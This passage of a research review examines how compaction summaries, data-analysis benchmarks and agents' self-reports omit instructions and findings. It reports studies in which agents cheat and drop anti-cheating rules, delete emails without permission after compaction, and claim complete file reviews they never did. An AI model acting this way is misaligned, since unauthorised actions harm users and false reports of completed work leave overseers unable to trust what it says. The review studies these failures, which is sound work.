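Good scores can hide omissions that the benchmark doesn't measure. The program-building tasks came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of these rules, even though its prompt asked the model to keep constraints that should persist. Across all their summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73.

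The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first summary, so summaries that left out rules didn't cause it. An agent that is already breaking a rule might even have less reason to include that rule in its summary.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people had given instructions along the way. An LLM found 269 requirements and checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, compared with 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The roughly sixfold difference is imprecise because the 6.2% represents only about six lost requirements.

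Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It rarely needs a rule to continue, but it may need one to continue correctly. The agent can also check its own files to work out what it was building, but a request to leave a certain folder alone may exist only in the conversation.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, they prompted it to continue without giving it permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so keeping an instruction in the context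 doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average, compared with 81% of the requirements in Salle and colleagues' real sessions. The 17% figure comes mostly from smaller open models, and the team made many of the conversations by joining separate ones on similar topics, which may have made a single instruction easier to overlook. But when they used instructions already in real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

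The length of the source had a large effect on how much the summaries kept. In one collection of agent conversations, they kept about 90% of the instructions when the source was 10,000 tokens long, and this share fell steadily as the source approached 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length. This is encouraging for extraction from single replies, which are shorter than any of these sources.

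Most models kept an instruction more often when it came near the end of the conversation, close to the request for a summary. Adding "This is an important constraint" also helped, and in one setup it raised the share of surviving instructions from 24.4% to 38.3%. Repeating the instruction throughout the conversation helped up to about 30 repetitions.

In data analysis, the closest equivalent is a condition that the user set earlier. If the analyst had told the chatbot to exclude refurbished phones, the extraction agent could still write that brand H gives the largest average discount without mentioning the exclusion. A colleague couldn't tell that the finding applies only to new phones. Neither study tested findings like this, but both suggest that such conditions are especially likely to be left out, because the table of results probably doesn't repeat them.

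### Summaries of summaries

Losses add up when a model summarises text that already contains an earlier summary. In Salle and colleagues' program-building tasks, where later text could not restore a lost rule, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports a similar loss of plain facts. An agent read a long document with twelve facts spread through it, taking it in pieces and summarising its notes from time to time. At the end it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when it had summarised most often. An agent that could look up the original text recalled about 95%.

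In a harsher test, *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) showed a coding agent ten facts once, such as a rollback deadline, and then deleted the file that contained them. During the rest of the run, 106 summaries contained none of the facts. Two contained all ten, but only because one of the agent's searches had happened to find them again, and they were missing from the next summary.

Even a fairly reliable extraction agent could lose many findings over repeated summaries. InsightLens captured 91.2% of findings in its test. If every pass kept that share and the losses were independent, about 63% (0.912⁵) would remain after five passes. The real figure would probably be higher, because a finding kept in one summary is likely to be the kind that the model keeps again. The remaining findings would therefore increasingly be results like brand H's discount.

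Tools for data analysis can largely avoid the problem by rereading the original answer each time, which coding agents can't easily do. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarising an 800,000-token history from scratch with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. At the same prices, rereading a 2,000-token analytical answer and writing 100 tokens of findings would cost about 2.5 cents.

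## Benchmarks of data-analysis agents

Most published tests of data-analysis agents cover the whole job, from a raw table to a list of findings. They use more datasets and much newer models than the InsightLens test. But they compare the agent's final list with findings that experts have already identified in the data, rather than with the results the agent had when it wrote the list.

### How InsightBench works

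To build InsightBench, Sahu and colleagues took table layouts from ServiceNow, a business software platform, and filled each of 100 datasets with 500 invented records. They planted trends with simple formulas. For the rise in the time it takes to resolve incidents, they used

resolution time = 1 + slope × (date opened − first date in the data).

Annotators then wrote a notebook for each dataset. Each notebook contains a goal, a series of questions, the code and chart that answer each question, and the resulting insight. It ends with a summary of the findings and recommended actions. The notebooks contain 475 insights in total.

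AgentPoirot, the agent that Sahu and colleagues built for InsightBench, starts from the goal and a description of the columns. It writes three broad questions and answers each one by running Python code and interpreting the output. It then does the same with four follow-up questions for each broad question, and condenses the resulting 15 insights into a summary. The model could drop a finding or its details when it turns code output into an insight, or when it summarises the insights. InsightBench compares the insights and the summary with the notebook, but not with the code output.

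The wording of the goal has a large effect on the insight score. With GPT-4o, AgentPoirot scored 0.60 when given the specific goal from the notebook and 0.40 when told only to find interesting trends.

### Recall and precision

The insight score is a form of recall. A judge model compares each reference insight with everything the agent reported, and the score averages the best matches:

recall = (1 / |*G*|) × Σ maxₐ *S*(*g*, *a*).

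*G* is the set of reference insights, and the sum runs over every *g* in it. *S*(*g*, *a*) is the judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the agent's insight *a* matches *g*.

An agent can raise its recall by reporting more, so Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, add a precision score that starts from the agent's list, *A*:

precision = (1 / |*A*|) × Σ max₉ *S*(*g*, *a*),

where the sum runs over every *a* in *A* and the maximum is over the reference insights *g*. They combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision).

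Suppose the phone dataset has three reference insights and an agent reports two. The judge's ratings might be:

| Reference insight | Match with "H has the largest average discount" | Match with "A has the smallest average discount" |
|---|---|---|
| H has the largest average discount | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A has the smallest average discount | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| F, G and H all average more than 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

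Recall is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.73, precision is (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.90, and F1 is 0.81. Because one of the agent's insights mentions brand H, the agent gets 0.4 for a finding it left out. If the judge could only answer yes or no, recall would be 2/3, or 0.67.

Precision does not penalise repetition, so it would stay at 0.90 if the agent repeated the line about brand H. It can also penalise valid insights that are missing from the references. If the agent instead added a true and useful warning that brand F has only four listings, and the best match for that warning scored 0.1, precision would fall to 0.63. Zhu and colleagues therefore also calculate a novelty score. Three language models check each insight that matches no reference, and it counts as valid if at least two accept it.

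### Scores from 2026

Three papers from 2026 report InsightBench results for newer models. *EvoOntology* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested a reference tool that an agent can query to find out what business terms mean and which columns hold them. The tool raised the insight scores of the three strongest models in the table below by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, so the table gives their scores without it.

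*DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a planner that asks questions and an executor that answers them with database queries. After some rounds, the system forms a thesis and uses it to guide further exploration. *CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026) has a model write ten analysis plans, carry out three or five of them in parallel, and combine the results. Its judge answers yes or no for each reference insight.

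| Source | System and model | Judge | Insights | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | AgentPoirot, GPT-4o | Llama 3 | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| Chong and colleagues | Simple agent, GPT-5.5 | Standard protocol | 52.9% | 47.6% |
| Chong and colleagues | Simple agent, GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard protocol | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| Chong and colleagues | Simple agent, Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard protocol | 54.9% | 49.9% |
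| Liu and colleagues | AgentPoirot, GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 47.1% | 46.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | DataSTORM, GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| Heuillet and Peddiraju | AgentPoirot, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, yes or no | 54.1% | – |
| Heuillet and Peddiraju | CIPHER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, yes or no | 55.1% | – |

These rows don't form one ranking. AgentPoirot scored 13 points lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, but the judge also changed between those two rows, which is a more likely explanation for the drop.

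Changing only the judge can shift an agent's score by several points. When Liu and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-30B as the judge instead of GPT-4o, DataSTORM's insight score rose from 61.9% to 69.3%. They avoided the original judge, Llama 3, because in their tests it nearly always gave 7 out of 10, a number that appears in its prompt, even when the insights clearly didn't match. Llama 3 can't have been this consistent for Sahu and colleagues, whose average insight scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.60. Still, the discrepancy is a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers.

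The tasks differ too. Heuillet and Peddiraju gave the agents the guiding questions from the notebooks, which removes much of the work of deciding where to look. They also count 428 reference insights, while the original paper counts 475. The safest comparisons are between systems in the same paper with the same judge. DataSTORM and AgentPoirot were compared this way, and DataSTORM led by 14.8 points with GPT-4o as the judge and by 19.4 points with Qwen.

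### Faults in the reference answers

Some of the missing points result from flaws in the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues examined 50 items sampled from InsightBench and found vague goals, missing tables and questions about columns that don't exist. Some reference insights duplicate each other. In one dataset, the finding that most hardware incidents involve printers appears twice, so an agent that leaves it out loses credit twice.

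According to another reference insight, there isn't enough data to analyse cost-reduction goals, but the table contains such goals. An agent that analyses them correctly would seem to have missed this insight.

Liu and colleagues also looked at 20 reference insights whose best match scored only 0.5. They blamed annotation errors for nine of these low scores. One such error was a claim that Tokyo and London had high retention, which nothing in the data supported. They looked only at insights that scored 0.5, so the 45% error rate can't be generalised to all the reference insights.

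For InsightEval, Zhu and colleagues wrote more specific goals and produced ten insights for each of 100 datasets. A language model drafted much of the material and people checked it. The new set also contains errors. In an example from the paper, a caller named David Loo reported significantly more incidents than other callers according to one reference insight, but according to another, every caller, including Loo, reported 125, so an accurate agent can't match both.

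### Do agents explore too narrowly?

Zhu and colleagues tested ten combinations of models and agents on InsightEval, and all ten had higher precision than recall. They conclude that agents explore narrowly, reporting safe findings, often more than once, and avoiding uncertain ones.

Average precision (0.466) is slightly higher than average recall (0.441). AgentPoirot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-V3 accounts for about half of this gap. For the other eight combinations of agent and model, the gap averages less than 0.02.

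The difference is probably more than noise, because it has the same direction every time. If anything, the number of insights should slightly favour recall, because each agent reports 12 insights and each dataset has 10 reference insights. A reference insight therefore has 12 chances of a lucky match, while a reported insight has 10.

But a consistent gap of this size is weak evidence of narrow exploration. If agents mostly stuck to safe findings that were in the reference set, precision should be high, yet the average best match is below 0.5. In Zhu and colleagues' worked example, recall was higher than precision. The agent captured nine of the ten reference insights (90% recall), and nine of its own 12 insights had a match (75% precision). Counting how often agents repeat themselves would test the claim more directly.

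### What a low recall can mean

A reference insight counts only if the agent finds and reports it and the judge recognises it. With yes-or-no matching and no false matches,

recall = share found × share of those reported × share of those recognised.

CIPHER's 55.1% could mean that the agent found 60% of the insights and reported 91.2% of them, the share that InsightLens captured in its own test. It could also mean that the agent found 92% and reported 60% of them, and only in this case would the agent have a serious problem with omissions. Both calculations assume a perfect judge.

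The limited evidence suggests that failure to find insights matters a lot. Liu and colleagues examined 20 half-matched insights and attributed the 11 without annotation errors to a failure to explore the relevant direction. Five of those 11 concerned trends over time. Eleven cases are too few to rule out losses in the write-up, and an insight that the system found but later dropped can look like one it never found.

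Sahu and colleagues varied the slope of the planted rise in resolution times. Below a slope of 0.1, AgentPoirot missed the trend with every model. Above that, it found the trend every time with GPT-4o but had particular difficulty with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models may have failed to detect a weak trend, or detected it and left it out as too minor.

DataSTORM's design could cause omissions in two ways. It keeps its findings in a store of limited size, where a stronger new finding can displace a weaker old one. It also truncates long query results and adds summary statistics, including the minimum, maximum, median, mean and five most frequent values. An eight-row table of phone discounts would probably be kept in full. If the table covered 800 brands, the planner might receive the highest and lowest discounts but not most of the values between them, unless it generated another question.

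Matching errors can also lower recall. Sahu and colleagues tried a faster method in which a model matched all the insights at once. Scores generally fell because the model often chose the wrong match for a reference insight when a better one was on the list.

#### Findings without their numbers

A single match score can also hide missing details. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' insights with findings from expert reports on six government datasets. GPT-4o rated 280 pairs from 1 to 5 on how closely the agent's insight matched the expert's in topic, argument, names and values.

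The agents did fairly well on topic and worse on argument and names. On values, no pair scored 3 or more. This resembles the case of the "top 10" films given without their titles, but the cause may be different. The agents received no specific question, so they had little reason to calculate the same figures as the experts, and they may have made mistakes in the calculations they attempted. Neither explanation applies to an extraction agent that reads eight finished averages.

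#### Why the summary score is not a loss rate

The insight score and the summary score have different scales, even when they share a judge. The insight score averages many separate matches, while the summary score comes from one overall comparison with a reference summary. Claude Opus 4.8's summary score is five points lower than its insight score, but this difference doesn't measure how much information it lost in summarising.

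Summaries can score higher than the insights they summarise. With Qwen as the judge, AgentPoirot scored 49.9% for insights and 51.5% for summaries. In Hasegawa and colleagues' tests, the summary score was higher for all eight combinations of model and agent. A summary can't restore findings that were missing from the list of insights, so these differences must come partly from the scoring.

Chong and colleagues also used DDR-Bench, which scores an agent's interpretation at each turn separately from its final synthesis. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.0% for the turns and 73.0% for the synthesis. GPT-5.5 rose from 60.6% to 64.2%, perhaps because a synthesis can combine results from several turns. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 77.6% to 60.6%. A drop that large might well be partly due to findings left out of the synthesis. These scores don't establish that newer models lose less, because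 the Sonnet result comes from an earlier set of tests that Chong and colleagues didn't run.

### Reports written from tables

Table-to-report benchmarks test whether a model's full article about a table includes certain key points. *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains 457 tables from industry and public bodies, 910 questions about them and 4,320 key points. To produce the key points, three language models wrote a report for each question, GPT-4o extracted the main content, and human annotators revised the results. A finding that all three models left out is unlikely to become a key point unless an annotator notices that it is missing.

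The best of 25 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 62.71% overall. This isn't a coverage rate, because it also includes numerical accuracy and writing quality. The coverage part is

coverage = *I*(*K*; *S*) / *H*(*K*).

*K* stands for the key points and *S* for small groups of the report's sentences. The method measures how similar each key point is to each group and rescales these similarities into probabilities. *H*(*K*) is the uncertainty about which key point has been drawn, and *I*(*K*; *S*) is how much knowing the matching sentences reduces that uncertainty.

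With this formula, a report can get full coverage despite omitting a key point. Suppose the key points are the three reference insights about phones, and a report has one sentence about H and one about A. Each sentence has a similarity of 1 with its own key point and 0 with everything else. The key point about discounts over 10% then gets a probability of zero and drops out of the calculation, so coverage is 100%. If that key point instead had a similarity of 0.2 with both sentences, coverage would be only 56%, even though the report would be slightly closer to the missing finding.

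In practice, similarity scores are rarely exactly zero, so such a report is unlikely to get a perfect score. But even a high score doesn't show that the report includes most of the key points.

*MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) uses the same formula for reports that also contain charts. The best model scored 68.9 out of 100 overall. Coverage is half of one of four equally weighted text scores, and text makes up 60% of the total. Coverage therefore has a weight of only 7.5% (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.6), so a report that earned no coverage points could still score above 90.

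### An experiment on extraction alone

To measure what extraction agents leave out, researchers would need to hold the analytical answer fixed and change only the agent that reads it. Heuillet and Peddiraju came close to this with CIPHER. They saved the logs of each analysis, then had both the model that had done the analysis and a stronger one from the same family combine the same results. The stronger model's answers contained 0.24 percentage points more of the reference insights, or about one insight in 428.

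Little may go missing at this stage, or both models may leave out the same things. Counting how many of the 428 insights were in the logs would help distinguish these explanations. Some insights may also have disappeared earlier, because each parallel analysis ends with its own summary.

The stronger model seemed to help more when there were more analyses to combine. Averaged across the published results, it scored about 0.7 points higher with five parallel analyses and about 0.2 lower with three. This is consistent with longer material being harder to condense, but repeated runs of the same set-up often varied by more than these differences.

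A full experiment could reuse InsightBench's datasets. One agent would analyse them, and people would label the findings in its saved answers, since those answers may omit trends planted in the data. Several extraction agents would then read the same answers. These agents would differ in one respect at a time, such as the model, the permitted length or the definition of interestingness, and each would be run several times. If the judge treated all the lists alike, any consistent difference in coverage or item recall would come from the extraction.

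Using the same answers for every agent also reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose one agent captures 91% of the findings and another 95%, and they differ on 8% of individual findings. About 390 independent findings would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, based on a standard calculation for paired results. That is roughly twice the number in the InsightLens test. Clustering would raise the number needed somewhat.

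## Omissions observed in hospitals, crisis reports and agents' own reports

In two studies where doctors checked AI-written summaries of medical records, omissions were more common than hallucinations. One study counted 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. The other found omissions in 47% of summaries and hallucinations in 42%. Lin and colleagues cite both as evidence that omission is the more common failure. Much of the difference between the two ratios seems to come from how the researchers counted.

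### Errors in medical summaries

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at UC San Diego Health. Ten physicians tried a summarising tool on real patient records in August and September 2024. They picked notes from a patient's chart for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 to summarise. They had to rate each summary and could add a comment. They rated 133 of the 208 summaries positively and commented on 147.

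Two reviewers sorted the comments by topic. Missing information came up 46 times, and hallucinated or wrong information 5 times. One summary left out the fact, recorded in the original note, that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant. Other gaps may have arisen because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, which sometimes limited it to two notes. The reviewers separately counted 27 comments about such limits.

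The physicians wrote down only what they noticed and thought worth mentioning, so dividing 46 by 147 wouldn't give an omission rate. Nobody graded how serious the omissions were.

The second study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), looked systematically for errors in summaries of 100 random visits to a San Francisco emergency department. GPT-4 turned the doctor's note from each visit into a discharge summary, with an instruction to add nothing. A typical note had about 800 words and a typical summary 235. Two resident physicians independently checked ten parts of every summary, such as symptoms and test results. They recorded an omission whenever the summary left out something from the note that they considered relevant.

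The 47% and 42% are shares of summaries with at least one error of that kind, so a summary with three omissions counts once. The published list of individual errors contains 64 omissions and 48 hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 15 were made-up details in place of identifying details that the hospital had removed from the notes for research. Another 24 were advice about follow-up care or when to return to hospital, which was often sensible but wasn't in the note.

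Removing these two groups brings the ratio close to the one from San Diego:

| What is counted | Omissions | Hallucinations | Omissions per hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues: summaries with at least one | 47 | 42 | 1.1 |
| Williams and colleagues: individual errors | 64 | 48 | 1.3 |
| The same, without filled-in blanks | 64 | 33 | 1.9 |
| The same, also without follow-up and return advice | 64 | 9 | 7.1 |
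| Kahl and colleagues: physicians' comments | 46 | 5 | 9.2 |

The 7.1 figure makes the model look better than it was, because some of the invented advice was a real error. One summary reported follow-up appointments with two specialists that were not in the note. But a busy physician might well not comment on an invented standard warning to come back if the pain gets worse, which would help explain why so few hallucinations appear in the San Diego comments.

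*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found per-sentence rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions in clinical notes. These rates could describe a problem similar to the 47% figure, even though they are much lower. If every sentence had an independent 3.45% chance of an omission, about half of all 20-sentence documents would contain at least one.

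#### How serious the omissions were

A senior emergency physician scored every error in GPT-4's San Francisco summaries from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, so most errors of both kinds were minor. Two omissions scored 4 (potential for permanent harm). One summary left out that staff had called an emergency stroke alert, and the other left out a patient's measured eye pressure. The worst error, which scored 6, was a hallucination in which GPT-4 filled a blank with a probable stroke when the patient had a migraine.

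The omissions only partly resemble the missing middle brands in the phone example. Five were normal examination findings that a doctor would still want to know, such as the absence of fever. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a study of tools that write notes from consultations, also lists normal findings among the most frequent omissions. Like brand F's discount, such findings are unremarkable but needed to answer some later question. However, the San Francisco summaries left out abnormal findings more often (13 times), including a cut and a heart murmur, and a preference for striking results can't explain those omissions.

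Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4. Hallucinations appeared in 64% of its summaries and 42% of GPT-4's, while omissions appeared in 50% and 47%. GPT-4's summaries were about a third shorter, so they might have been expected to omit more. Still, the comparison suggests that a drop in hallucinations doesn't guarantee a similar drop in omissions.

Human summaries leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases. Some of the human summaries in those cases lacked detail, and one had a significant omission. Without a similar check of doctors' own discharge summaries, we can't conclude from the 47% that GPT-4 did worse than a doctor would have.

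None of these rates should be applied to data analysis, where an extraction agent usually has a specific question and a much shorter source. Medical summaries serve readers with different needs, and Kahl and colleagues suspect that using one fixed prompt for both emergency and primary care caused some of the omissions.

### Disaster reports that cover the right topics

After a disaster, humanitarian organisations publish situation reports to update responders on needs, casualty figures and relief efforts. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 of these reports with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from tweets. The reports covered five disasters, including Cyclone Idai in 2019. Each machine report was based on up to 400 English-language tweets from one day.

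Kumar used a language model to identify the topics in 56 human-written reports on Idai, then settled on 15, such as food, funding and access to the affected area. A judge model marked each topic as present (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0) in a report, and the report's score was the average of these marks.

With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best machine set-up scored 0.827 on Idai and the human reports scored 0.821, a difference far too small to be meaningful. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the machine scored 0.819 and the human reports 0.845. Two other judges also put the human reports first. Gemini was the only judge to put the machine first, but it also agreed best with Kumar's own labels, on 91 of 100 items, so choosing the most reliable judge doesn't settle which was better.

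A bigger problem is probably that the judges saw only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and 30 of the 56 human reports on Idai were longer. When Gemini reread 12 long reports from three disasters in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056. A rise of that size in the 30 long Idai reports would add 0.03 to the human average, about five times the machine's lead. However, the topics came from these same human reports, which favours the humans.

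The machine reports covered topics much more completely than figures. For the three main disasters, they contained only 5.4% to 11.0% of the numbers in official reports from the same day. They also stated their date, issuing organisation and report number less fully than the human reports did, for every disaster and according to every judge.

The models never saw most of the missing figures, so these do not count as omissions here. Kumar searched each day's tweets for the official numbers and checked a sample of the results by hand. In that sample, 45 of the 50 figures marked absent were in fact absent. Only 4 of 25 matches referred to the same thing, so most were coincidences. The machine reports stayed close to their source. Between 85% and 90% of their numbers matched one in the tweets, and 24 of 25 sampled matches were genuine.

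An extraction agent is in a better position because the code output contains every figure it needs. But a judge that looks only for topics could give the agent's list a similarly inflated score, because the line about brands H and A mentions discounts by brand.

### Agents that report on files they never opened

An agent's final report on its own work is also a summary, and a reader may have no other account of what the agent did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports are accurate. They asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as a payments service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The files contained planted defects, and every collection fitted into the context windows of the eight proprietary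 models.

A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, at least one required file went unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of unread files:

| What the report told the reader | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| It claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
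| It did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| It admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds misleading. The combined share of these two kinds ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full.

Some misleading reports contained no false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents. The line about brands H and A is misleading in much the same way.

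These tests concern material the agent never read, not material it read and then left out. Smyth and colleagues also made their scenarios hard to review thoroughly, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaiming. The 67.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often agents skip files in ordinary work. It is even less relevant to an extraction agent, which receives the whole analytical answer in its prompt.

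In one result closer to extraction, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context. The other 16.8% includes omissions, but also cases where the agent probably never recognised the defect. In the proof review, for example, some agents restated a faulty step in its correct form and then approved it.

#### When agents delegate the reading

In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the total number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183, so delegation was still better for readers overall.

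The share may be higher because the main agent has to rely on its subagents' reports. If a subagent doesn't report that it skipped a file, the main agent may lack the information it needs to disclose the gap. An orchestrator that receives only extracted findings from its workers would have the same problem.

#### Complaints from real coding sessions

Misleading reports also occur outside constructed tests. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) used a language model to search logs of 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Only 4.3% clearly involved an agent losing track of earlier context, which can happen when compaction removes instructions.

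The number of these episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that involved misreporting rose. The rise is not statistically significant when code editors and command-line tools are analysed separately, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Many omissions are probably also missing from the logs, because developers can't object to gaps they don't notice.

### Why an undisclosed gap does more harm

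If the extraction agent had added "six other brands not shown" to its line about H and A, the list would still lack brand F, but the colleague who needs every brand above 10% would know to open the original answer.

The decision to do so can be written as a simple rule. A reader should go back to the source if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that something the reader needs is missing, *L* is the cost of acting without it and *c* is the cost of checking. If a check takes two minutes and a mistake costs an hour, checking is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds 1 in 30. A declared gap tells the reader where *p* is high. If gaps are undeclared, the reader has to use the same average *p* for every finding.

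In the InsightLens test, 17 failures in 100 queries affected at most 17 answers. At two minutes per answer, a careful reader could check the affected answers in at most 34 minutes if the list marked every gap, but would need 200 minutes to check all 100 if it marked none. Having to check every answer would remove most of the benefit of the list, so undisclosed gaps make even the complete findings less useful.

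Disclosure helps only if readers can trust it. In the file-review tests, 409 reports falsely claimed a complete review, and agents read at least part of every file in only 366 runs. Even if the reports from those 366 runs all made the same claim, more than half of the claims would have been false, so a reader could learn very little from one.

Agents that admitted incomplete coverage missed more of the planted defects (76.8%) than those that falsely claimed a complete review (58.2%) or those that touched every file (32.4%). This is partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were particularly hard to find. But readers of the reports that admitted gaps at least knew that more checking was necessary. In one, Claude Opus 5 named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

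Readers are unlikely to notice undisclosed gaps. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find faults in explanations of eight AI-written analyses. The explanations came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus. Participants noticed explicit errors more often than missing elements. For example, when the AI had to add useful variables for predicting sales, nobody pointed out any that it had left out.

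In one task, similar to the request for each brand's discount, the question was how much sales would rise if the company optimised its price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, with new answers set out in clear steps, eight of nine noticed. Only four of nine did when the steps also came with alternative methods, perhaps because the extra text was distracting. The groups were very small, but the results suggest that people can spot a gap when the request makes it obvious and the answer is easy to scan, though a colleague who has only the extracted list may never see the request.

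### Data-analysis assistants in use

No published field report appears to count omissions by a data-analysis assistant in everyday use. The closest evidence is a controlled test of an internal agent at a large online marketplace, described in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the agent 50 business questions and ran each one three times with two model configurations. Experts had written complete reference answers for the ten finance questions, including the breakdowns an analyst should provide.

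With the stronger configuration, 27 of the 30 finance answers left out the expected breakdown. One question was how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. The agent's revenue totals were within about 0.3% of the correct figures, but it didn't work out how much of the change came from the number of projects and how much from revenue per project, so a manager wouldn't learn why revenue had changed.

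In that case the agent never calculated the breakdown, so an extraction agent could copy every finding from the answer and still produce an incomplete list. Ten questions from one company are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Reports from deployed tools tend to measure things other than omissions. *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (2025) describes a tool that has helped IT support staff analyse customers' log files since March 2024. The paper's evidence includes estimates of time saved and optional feedback on 565 support tickets, about 24% of the total. Like the physicians' comments in San Diego, such feedback can include only the omissions that users notice.

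Users' edits might be a better source of field data. When the ten data workers in Gu and colleagues' study summarised their old chatbot sessions, seven added details about how they had done the analysis. One warned that the chatbot had originally replaced missing values with averages and that the reader should double-check the cleaned file. Another said a regenerated summary was so short that it "just feels like I'm not giving them enough information". The participants had chosen much of the material for these summaries themselves, so their additions don't measure what a model leaves out. But a deployed tool could save each extracted list and the version the analyst sends, then count the names, values and conditions that people put back.

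## Tests of ways to reduce omissions

It would be better to stop the agent from dropping names and numbers than to have analysts put them back by hand. Weng and colleagues suggest more effective instructions but didn't test any. Linking each finding to its evidence, as InsightLens does, seems to be the only remedy anyone has tried on analytical answers. Tests of the other remedies used patents, web pages, drug data and agents' working histories, so their figures may not apply to an extraction agent.

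### Asking for every item

Telling a model to be complete helps somewhat. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) prompted models to prioritise completeness, conciseness or a balance of the two when summarising short texts such as news stories and how-to articles. GPT-4o and other commercial models shifted in the requested direction, according to a scoring method based on key facts. But SummLLaMA, an open model that other researchers had trained to write good summaries in general, favoured conciseness whatever the prompt asked for.

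Such instructions are less effective when the format is short. *sui-1* (2026) describes a model that adds citations to its summaries, and reports lower coverage when the user wants bullet points or a short summary. The strongest model in its comparison scored 0.958 for factual accuracy but 0.705 for coverage. An extraction agent always writes in a short format, so it may need a firmer instruction than a model writing a full report.

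Chain-of-density prompting, an older technique that Adams and colleagues introduced in 2023, has GPT-4 rewrite a summary several times, adding named entities each time without making it longer. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, annotators in the original study found the resulting summaries comparable to human-written ones.

*Chain of Summaries* (Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech, 2025) reports a later, less encouraging test, in which GPT-4o-mini answered quiz questions from summaries alone. It scored 0.73 with chain-of-density summaries, the same as with ordinary ones. The fixed length is probably a disadvantage when the answer is a list. Once a sentence about discounts reaches the limit, adding brand G's average means removing something else.

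In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human summaries remained more informative than those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, even when the researchers made the prompts more specific or asked the models to reason first.

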